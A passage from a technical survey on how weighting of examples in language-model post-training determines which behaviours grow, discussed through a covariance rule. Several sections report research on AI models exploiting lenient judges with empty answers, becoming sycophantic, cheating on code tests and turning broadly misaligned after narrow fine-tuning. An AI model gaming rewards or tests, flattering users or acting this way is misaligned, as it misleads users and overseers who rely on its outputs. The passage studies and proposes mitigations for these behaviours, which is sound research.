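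Even so, training on such prompts helped in the arithmetic-puzzle experiment of Heckel and colleagues. One of their rules gave each answer a weight of −1/2 if all 16 answers to a puzzle were wrong. Changing that weight to zero lowered the final accuracy and made training less stable. A smaller step size restored stability but not accuracy. They also compared two methods that weight prompts by $1/p$. Rejection sampling did significantly worse than the method that used both right and wrong answers.

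Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree about all-wrong prompts:

- Xiong and colleagues added these prompts to a method that already pushed down too hard. With one correct answer in four, their weights of +1 and −1 sum to −2. In the rule that Heckel and colleagues used, the weights sum to zero whenever at least one answer is correct, so only the all-wrong prompts push down overall.
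- Sixteen answers average out more noise than four.
- The Llama model had already been through instruction tuning, whereas the puzzle model started at 2.5% accuracy and may have had more simple faults for negative weights to remove.
- Xiong and colleagues judged their variants mainly by reward during training, and Heckel and colleagues by accuracy on new puzzles.

Heckel and colleagues also ran into the problem that Xiong and colleagues describe. Their Llama model could solve almost none of the GSM8K questions at first, so prompts for which it produced no correct answer would have dominated the updates. They gave those prompts zero weight for the first 50 or 100 steps.

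A related method penalizes whole groups of answers without knowing whether they are wrong. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with no answer key, using agreement among the model's own answers instead. When too few answers agree, the method treats them all as failures and lowers the weight on each by a fixed amount. Qwen3-4B averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for a method that rewards only the majority answer and 51.4% for GRPO with an answer key. The method also changes how much each candidate answer and each prompt counts, so the penalty may account for only part of the gain.

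Much of the disagreement about failures comes from the choice of measure. Xiong and colleagues report the average accuracy of single answers, and by that measure rejection sampling nearly matched GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also found only a two-point gap between GRPO and training on correct answers alone for single answers to MATH. The gap doubled at pass@256, and in the rewrite task it was largest on problems that the starting model could hardly solve. The RL's Razor experiments found that negative examples made little difference to forgetting.

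## Which behaviours a choice of weights strengthens

GRPO strengthens features that are more common among a prompt's successes than among its failures. This is one case of a more general rule that also covers filtering and exponential weights. The rule predicts which behaviours a model learns from a given weighting of examples, including behaviours that nobody meant to reward.

### The covariance rule

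Suppose the policy answers one prompt many times and each answer $y$ gets a weight $w(y)\ge 0$. Training then refits the policy until it reproduces the weighted sample exactly. The new probabilities are

$$\pi'(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,w(y)}{\bar w},\qquad \bar w=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$$

Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $f$ is the share of answers with the behaviour. That share changes by

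$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[wf]}{\bar w}-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(w,f)}{\bar w}$$

Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of answers, and those answers have an average weight of 2 while the rest average 1. The mean weight is 1.2 and the covariance between weight and behaviour is $0.2\times0.8\times(2-1)=0.16$, so the share rises by $0.16/1.2$, or 13 points, to one third. Multiplying the behaviour's odds of 1:4 by the ratio of the two average weights gives the same answer more quickly, since the new odds are 2:4. If the ratio stays at 2, five rounds of refitting bring the behaviour to 89%.

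By this formula, a behaviour grows if the answers that contain it get more weight on average than the others, whatever the reason for their scores. The formula also works when $f$ is a quantity such as length. Evolutionary biologists use it, with fitness in place of weight, as part of the Price equation.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the rule for the exponential weights of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and for choosing the best of $N$ samples. Best-of-$N$ sampling gives an answer a weight of $N\,U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. With eight samples, the top answer gets a weight of 8 and a median answer gets about 0.06.

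### How gradient steps depart from the rule

The rule assumes a complete refit and treats each prompt separately. Real training takes small steps with parameters that all prompts share.

In a softmax policy with one score per answer, a small policy-gradient step changes a behaviour's share in proportion to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(w(y)-\bar w\big)\big(f(y)-\bar f\big)$$

where $\bar f$ is the behaviour's current share. The covariance has the same form but with $\pi(y)$ in place of $\pi(y)^2$, so gradient steps pay extra attention to common answers. This can even reverse the direction of change. Suppose the toy policy's answers A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, get weights of 0, 1 and 10, and that A and C both open with a compliment. A full refit raises the share of compliments from 70% to 77%. A small gradient step lowers it, because A loses probability faster than C gains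 it.

The extra factor also matters when a checker accepts wrong answers. Correct answers and accepted errors both get a weight of one, so a refit leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but gradient steps change it. In the earlier example where the checker accepted both B and C, many small steps took B from 30% to 80% and left C at 10%. If B is wrong and C is correct, errors rose from 75% to 89% of accepted answers. At that point, further training raises the reward and makes the correct answer rarer.

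Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show when this happens in a model with shared parameters. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, which always favours their growth. A second effect depends on what the answers have in common. If the direction that separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, the errors grow faster. If it favours correct answers, it can stop the errors from growing. In a language model they trained, reward rose while correctness fell. They also prove that a method with access only to the checker's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because accepted errors and correct answers look identical in the training record. This applies to every weighting formula computed from those verdicts.

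An update on one prompt can also affect others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared models' hidden states for different samples. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. As long as these similarities are not negative, one component of the update from a rewarded token raises that token more than any other, even on an unrelated prompt. The other component can be more specific to the prompt, but rewarding a token will still tend to strengthen it somewhat in contexts where it was not rewarded.

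### Habits that accompany reward

ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" is a well-documented example. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers happened to give higher scores to creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the other modes.

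The covariance rule explains the growth within the Nerdy personality but not the spread to other modes. The Decoder attributes that spread to a feedback loop during training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

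The mix of prompts in the training set can also make a behaviour more common. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles in which symbols replace numbers. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits puzzles where the result is unknown. Backward reasoning undoes them, which suits puzzles where the starting value is unknown. After fine-tuning, the model chose between the two at random. During GRPO training it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and the share of forward reasoning settled at the share of unknown-result puzzles in the training set, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The covariance for forward reasoning was positive on those puzzles and negative on the others, so its rise to 90% does not show that reinforcement learning favours it in general.

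### Behaviours that are never sampled

A behaviour whose share is zero has zero covariance with any weight. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by setting the starting probability of a target behaviour, writing out a particular film quotation. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded only the full quotation. The table shows how often each model produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

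| Model | Boosted copy | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation began at zero and stayed there. With rewards of one and zero, a complete refit would take any starting share above zero to 100% in one round. Real training fell short of this rule in the middle cases. At 0.48%, the model produces the quotation about once in 200 attempts, so most small batches contain no quotation to reinforce.

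Partial credit helped. When the reward was based on how many edits separated the output from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50%. On one problem from the 2025 AIME, a right-or-wrong reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 3.9% to only 10.2%, but it reached 92.2% when a language model gave credit for five intermediate steps. Some of the policy's samples already contained those steps, so the steps could gain weight. Once they were common, the whole solution appeared more often.

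Clay and colleagues show that a dense reward can strengthen rare behaviours, but their evidence does not establish their conclusion that it can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model. The two models that succeeded only with partial credit began at 0.48% and 3.9%, so the behaviour was rare but present. The copy trained to avoid the AIME answer earned increasing partial credit but never solved the problem. The reward also relied on a list of steps written for that one problem, and few real tasks have such a list.

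The puzzle experiment supports the same conclusion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only one of the two methods. These models were about 80% accurate on easy puzzles, as was the model fine-tuned on both. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model with both methods to at least 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither discovered the method it lacked.

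### Why wrong answers can grow longer

GRPO's original loss averages over each response's tokens, so each token gets the response's weight divided by the number of tokens. In the earlier batch with two correct answers out of eight, a wrong answer's weight of −0.58 becomes −0.0029 per token if the answer has 200 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000.

Among wrong answers, then, longer ones have higher (less negative) weights. The covariance between weight and length is positive, so wrong answers should get longer. (Negative weights rule out an exact refit, but if we refit with weights $1+\varepsilon w$ for a small $\varepsilon$, the change is still proportional to the covariance.) Among correct answers, the covariance is negative because shorter ones get larger positive weights.

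Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides every response by the same constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both methods. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even as the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, some of the difference may come from dropping the division by the standard deviation. The finding matters for reading training curves because developers had often taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's published objective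 does not contain it.

Later measurements suggest a modest effect. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers went from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO while correct ones stayed at 212, on a test of only 100 school math problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that positive and negative weights roughly balance within a GRPO step, which limits the bias. GSPO clips whole responses, which leaves mostly positive examples in its updates, so the same division makes responses progressively shorter. The bias comes from the weights rather than from reinforcement learning as such, since *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found it in a form of filtered supervised training that included wrong answers, which produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

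Dividing by the total number of tokens in a group gives longer responses more influence, which *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes as another bias. But the plain policy gradient does the same, because a longer response has more terms in its log-probability.

### How unequal weights narrow the range of answers

A refit moves the policy away from its starting distribution whenever the weights are unequal. From the formula for $\pi'$, the distance is

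$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\log\bar w-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]$$

This distance is zero if all the weights are equal and positive otherwise, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. If three answers are equally common and score −1, 0 and 1, weights of $e^{\text{score}}$ change their shares to 9%, 24% and 67%, which is a distance of 0.31 from the original shares. Reversing or shuffling the scores gives the same distance.

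In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two collections of answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Each answer's weight was proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its standardised score among the answers to the same question. They used $\lambda=0$ for equal weights, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$ to favour popular answers, and $\lambda=-0.5$ and $\lambda=-1$ to favour unpopular ones. The answers and the rest of the training stayed the same.

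Favouring popular answers improved the models' fit to people's preferences on new pairs, and favouring unpopular ones worsened it. But at full strength, both made the models worse than equal weighting did at predicting unseen human answers, in all four combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then shuffled the popular-answer weights at random within each question, ten times per combination. All 40 shuffled runs also predicted unseen human answers worse than equal weighting did, and none gained as much preference fit as the real weights. The loss therefore came from weighting answers unequally, while the change in preference fit depended on which answers the weights favoured.

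DPO showed a similar trade-off. When it started from a model already fitted to the human answers, it moved the model's own outputs further from those answers in all four cases. When it started from the ordinary chat model, it moved the outputs closer to the human answers in three of the four cases, because the preference pairs also gave the model examples of how people write.

Unequal weights can increase variety. For example, weights of 1, 2 and 6 on the toy policy's three answers would make them equally likely, but a judge who scores answers on quality would produce such weights only by accident. An assistant also may not need all the variety in what people write, since some of it is wrong or rude.

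The loss of reasonable views is a greater concern. Suppose labellers prefer one of two views 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20 under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta=0.1$, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the majority view by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so a policy that began evenly split ends up expressing that view 88% of the time.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such a model can still express the other view when asked. They trained models on everyday dilemmas that pit two cultural values against each other, such as individual freedom and loyalty to the group, and always favoured one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. They also became steadily worse at answering from the opposing view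 when told to. DPO and reinforcement learning had both effects too, and with a weaker KL penalty the models lost more of their ability to answer from the opposing view.

The covariance rule predicts the new default but does not cover the lost ability, because an instruction to take the other side is a different prompt. In most failures, the model also could not recognise which answer matched the requested view. When the researchers trained the final Llama models only to recognise the matching answers, both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their default. The recognition questions closely resembled the test instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that one-sided training had made the other view hard to access but had not erased it.

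### A rare exploit under different weights

Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are poor and score 0, 29% are good and score 1, and 1% contain a worthless trick that earns a higher score from the judge. The table shows the trick's share of answers after one complete refit.

| Weighting | Trick scores 3 | Trick scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer that scores at least 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Keep the best of 8 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
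| Exponential weights, $\beta=1$ | 12% | 99% |

A filter with a fixed threshold ignores how far the trick's score exceeds the threshold. The trick's share grows only because the filter removes poor answers, and it stays at 3.3% in further rounds. Keeping the best of eight answers also ignores the size of the score, but it selects an answer that uses the trick whenever one appears, so the trick's share rises to 47% after a second round and 99% after a third. Exponential weights are the most sensitive to a single extreme score.

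GRPO's division by the standard deviation works differently. The next table shows the weights in a group of eight answers, of which one is a trick, two are good and five are poor.

| Trick's score | Trick | Each good answer | Each poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 | +2.39 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| 10 | +2.62 | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| 100 | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

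The trick's weight cannot exceed $\sqrt7$, or 2.65, however high it scores. Without the division, a score of 100 would give it a weight of 87. But an extreme score also raises the mean, so GRPO starts to make good answers less likely along with the poor ones. The results in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are consistent with the cap limiting such tricks. When a fixed template earned an extreme reward, GRPO was slower to exploit it than the leave-one-out method, which has no such cap. Other factors matter too, since DAPO had the lowest rate of hacking among the largest models tested.

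Dividing by the standard deviation can also weaken a remedy for hacking. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a correction in which a stronger checker audits some responses and inverse probability weights make up for those it skips. Hacking levelled off at 0.82% with this correction, but at 19.06% in a run that added this division. Such a correction relies on a few large adjustments, which the division shrinks.

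If the judge can only accept or reject, the trick scores no more than a good answer, and the division has the opposite effect. On a hard prompt, the trick may be the only accepted answer among eight, so it gets the full weight of 2.65. On an easy prompt where the judge also accepts six others, it gets 0.38.

### Predicting which loophole a policy finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this with real judges. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. These judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted the pattern and how often the starting policy produced it. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*, which is its effective weight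 at the start of training.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest starting frequency in only two. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit. It accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other judge in one.

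An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. Consistent with this difference, the policy found an exploit on hard problems but not on easy ones in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, and the reverse never happened.

The timing suggests that gradient steps describe these runs better than complete refits do. Under repeated refits, a rare pattern's frequency would multiply by a constant factor each round, so halving its starting frequency would only add a fixed delay. Under gradient steps, the softmax formula contains the squared probability, so halving the starting frequency doubles the wait. In the runs, the time before exploitation began was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded samples.

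Later in training, the judge's acceptance rate mattered more. Once the first exploit filled most groups, the average reward rose to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepted more often could still be strengthened. In four runs, the researchers had planted one frequent pattern and one that the judge accepted more readily. In three of those runs, the second had replaced the first by step 300.

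These results all required planting the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of them, and runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments are therefore better for predicting which of several available exploits appears first than for predicting how often exploitation happens in practice.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, is usually much more common than a trick of this kind, so even a small difference in weight can strengthen it. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

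This difference predicted the effect of selection. Choosing the best response from larger sets of samples made another model more sycophantic on those questions and less on the rest. A version trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the whole set than its supervised starting point, even though most questions favoured correction. This is consistent with the rule, because the change on each question depends on both the size of the difference and $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement. If a model already corrects the user almost every time on a question, it has little sycophancy there to amplify.

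When the KL penalty is weak, training can strengthen a behaviour that has a lower average score. Suppose correcting replies all score 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and 5% score 5, so agreeing replies average only 0.25. With $\beta=5$, agreeing replies also have the lower average exponential weight, 1.09 against 1.22, and training makes agreement less likely. With $\beta=1$, the rare high scores raise their average weight to 8.4, against 2.7 for correcting replies, and the odds of agreement triple.

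The difference in reward comes from the labels, and it depends on how strong labellers' preference is on each pair, not only on which kind of reply they choose more often overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average difference in reward is the average log-odds of labellers choosing agreement, taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time on nine such pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward even though labellers choose agreement more often.

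The odds rule also gives a way to keep agreement from growing. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting replies. Subtracting $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing reply makes the two averages equal, so agreement stays at its starting rate. In the example with $\beta=1$, the penalty is 1.12. Shapira and colleagues prove that when agreement would otherwise grow, the penalty gives the policy closest to the uncorrected optimum among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty requires a detector that can tell agreement from correction, and the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

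## Whether equal weights teach the same lesson

The covariance rule predicts which behaviours a set of example weights will make more common on the training prompts, but two groups of results limit what can be inferred from the weights alone. In networks large enough to fit all their data, very different example weights can lead to the same model. Language models trained on identical responses with identical example weights have also learned opposite habits.

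### How weights can lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cat pictures from dog pictures and gave one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the networks' answers. After enough passes over the data, the share of test pictures labelled as dogs no longer depended on the class weights. On an average test picture, 82% of the networks trained with different class weights gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same class weights but different random starts.

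This happens when a network can separate its training data, meaning it can label every example correctly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, then has no minimum because scaling up the network's scores always lowers the loss, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains.

A case with two examples shows what becomes of the weights. Put a positive example at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-1$, and let the classifier predict "positive" wherever its score $ax+b$ is above zero. Its margins on the two examples are $u=a+b$ and $v=a-b$. The loss $w_+e^{-u}+w_-e^{-v}$ behaves like weighted cross-entropy once the margins are large. With very small gradient steps from zero, the margins after training time $t$ are

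$$u=\log(1+2w_+t),\qquad v=\log(1+2w_-t)$$

Each weight affects its example's margin through a logarithm. If the positive example has ten times the weight of the negative one, the difference between their margins, $u-v$, settles at $\log 10$, or about 2.3, while both margins keep growing. The boundary between the two predictions lies at $-(u-v)/(u+v)$, so it moves back toward the midpoint, where equal weights would have put it from the start.

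| Training time | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary with weights of 10 and 1 | −0.47 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear classifiers in general. On separable data, the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$. The weights affect only how soon the boundary gets close. On data the classifier cannot separate, the weights help determine the final solution.

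Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to weights that change during training. For a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each update moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every example exactly, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at that set. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided each weight settles at a value above zero.

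That condition matters because a weight of zero removes the example, whereas in this regime even a weight of 1/256 eventually has the same effect as a weight of one. Byrd and Lipton found that deleting part of one class changed the trained network's predictions, and that extra weight on the remaining examples did not undo the change.

Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights. A penalty on large parameters also preserves it to some extent, since it keeps the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not preserve it. Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. If the training error can still fall below $\epsilon$, the model's predictions differ from those of an unweighted model by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

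### Whether language models train for long enough

Most alignment training probably stops well before this point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the results for extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the three or four usual for that model. Preference training and supervised fine-tuning also tend to last only a few passes. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* treats single-pass training as a separate case.

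Much of the data also can't be fit exactly. If a prompt appears with two different responses, no policy can give both a probability of one. With weights of 3 and 1, the best fit gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, however long training lasts. Rejection sampling often keeps several responses to a prompt, and the forum datasets that Yuan and colleagues reweighted contained many answers to each question. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new data, so there is no fixed dataset to fit. A KL penalty gives training a finite optimum that depends on the rewards. The theorems don't cover negative weights.

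The experiments in earlier sections fit this assessment. Dynamic fine-tuning's gains came only from changing the token weights. MaxRL overtook GRPO in single attempts at school math problems only after many training passes, and an effect that fades with training would have shrunk by then.

The theory is more relevant to supervised training for many passes on a small dataset with one response per prompt, and to long DPO training on pairs that have only one label each, since DPO's loss on such pairs has no minimum either. In both cases, tripling the weight of some examples may make little difference by the end of training. Repeating one of the comparisons above for many more passes would show whether the gap between weighting rules closes.

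### The same responses under another prompt

In October 2025, two teams published papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, describing a method that changes the training prompts but not the responses or their weights. To keep a model from learning a bad habit from its training data, a developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show that habit, then removes the instruction when the model is in use.

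In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this by rewriting answers to school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them for one pass, with an instruction to use Spanish, an instruction to use capitals, or neither. The table shows how often each model showed only one of the two habits when the prompt merely asked it to be a concise, helpful assistant.

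| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without an instruction learned both habits. Each of the others mostly learned the habit its instruction didn't mention, although no training example showed that habit alone. The effect depended somewhat on the test prompt. When that prompt didn't ask for a concise answer, the model trained with the Spanish instruction wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

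No weighting of these responses could have produced this split. Every response was in Spanish and in capitals, so the covariance between weight and either habit is zero for any weights. Weighting individual tokens would not obviously help either, since a capitalised Spanish word shows both habits.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on four faults: code that passes only the visible test, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with a user's wrong answer, and insults in online debate. In the coding experiment, every training example was a function that cheated by returning the one value the test expected, and the inoculating instruction asked for this. With two of the four instructions tested, Qwen2-7B solved more problems properly than it had before training. Filtering out cheats would have discarded the entire dataset, but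 the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow a request from those examples.

### Why the instruction matters

An update raises a response's score less when the model already gives the response a high probability. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model expects Spanish, and the capitals are the main thing left to learn. Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let $T_0$ be how often the starting model shows a habit under the ordinary prompt, $T_s$ how often it does so under the instruction, and $T^*$ how often the training data show it. After training with the instruction, the rate under the ordinary prompt is about

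$$T_0+k\,(T^*-T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time by default and 80% of the time when told to, and all the training examples cheat. If $k=1$, training with the instruction raises the default rate to 25%. Training without it raises the rate to 100%.

In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to one for most traits. But when the data were both playful and empathetic, an instruction to be playful also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

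The formula implies that the best instruction is the one that most reliably produces the habit before training. In four of five cases, how reliably an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen2 coding model, some instructions worked even though none had produced cheating before training. Small changes in wording could also have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In preliminary runs, longer training weakened the instructions' protective effect.

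A model's earlier training affects what it learns from the same responses, prompts and example weights. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when its prompt named it Alice and Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. They then trained it on German answers. When the prompt in this second stage called it a helpful assistant, it started to speak German as Bob too, but when the prompt called it Alice, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. A model that skipped the first stage and was trained on German answers as Alice also spoke German as Bob.

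Some of these results may arise because the model learns to show a trait only when it sees the exact words of the training prompt, whatever they mean. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that arbitrary fixed prompts can keep traits from appearing elsewhere, and that rephrasing the instruction between examples reduces this effect. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse.

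Developers can also combine inoculation with changes to the pretraining data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found no measurable interference between the two in models with 6.9 billion parameters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An earlier experiment changed the prompts and kept the responses. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary code. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In a control dataset, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on that dataset showed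 no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

Training data can cause misalignment without containing anything harmful. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also gave more misaligned answers. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models trained on insecure code with this instruction still wrote insecure code, so the instruction had mainly changed how much the training affected their other behavior.

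Dubiński and colleagues found that models still learn some of the broader lesson. GPT-4.1 models trained on the control dataset almost never gave misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, but they did so 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned teaching materials and a legitimate purpose. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers under either kind of prompt. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

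The same paper includes a fairly direct test of effective weights. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions, then asked general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to answer in a Python template that resembled the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, template |
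|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Going from 20% to 90% multiplies the ratio of insecure to ordinary examples by 36. In GPT-4o, this raised the rate under the template by less than three points, while the template made a difference of more than 20 points. Models trained on insecure code alone misbehave on many plain questions, but even at 90% insecure code, the remaining conversations were enough to make the models look safe on them. One likely reason is that the model learns from the ordinary examples where the bad behaviour does not belong, and a modest number of them is enough. As with the cats and dogs, whether an example was present mattered more than its exact weight.

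Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during production training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompts greatly reduced this misalignment. Such a prompt might say that cheating is allowed on these tasks. Cheating can earn the same reward with or without the prompt, but with the prompt it no longer goes against what the user wants. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the problem outside a production system in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

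This comparison is less controlled than the supervised ones, because in reinforcement learning the prompt also changes what the policy writes. Dubiński and colleagues partly separated the two effects. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against telling obvious lies and trained it either on its own lies or on another model's. When they put the inoculation prompt back at test time, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on the other model's. For Qwen3-32B, training on its own lies did not substantially help.

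How broadly a narrow lesson generalizes depends partly on the starting model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model learns something that isn't visible in its training examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes took on the same obsession. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists of numbers from an owl-loving teacher, the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 10% to 25%.

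No example in this dataset mentions owls, so filtering out mentions of owls would remove nothing, and the covariance between any weights and the mention of owls is zero.

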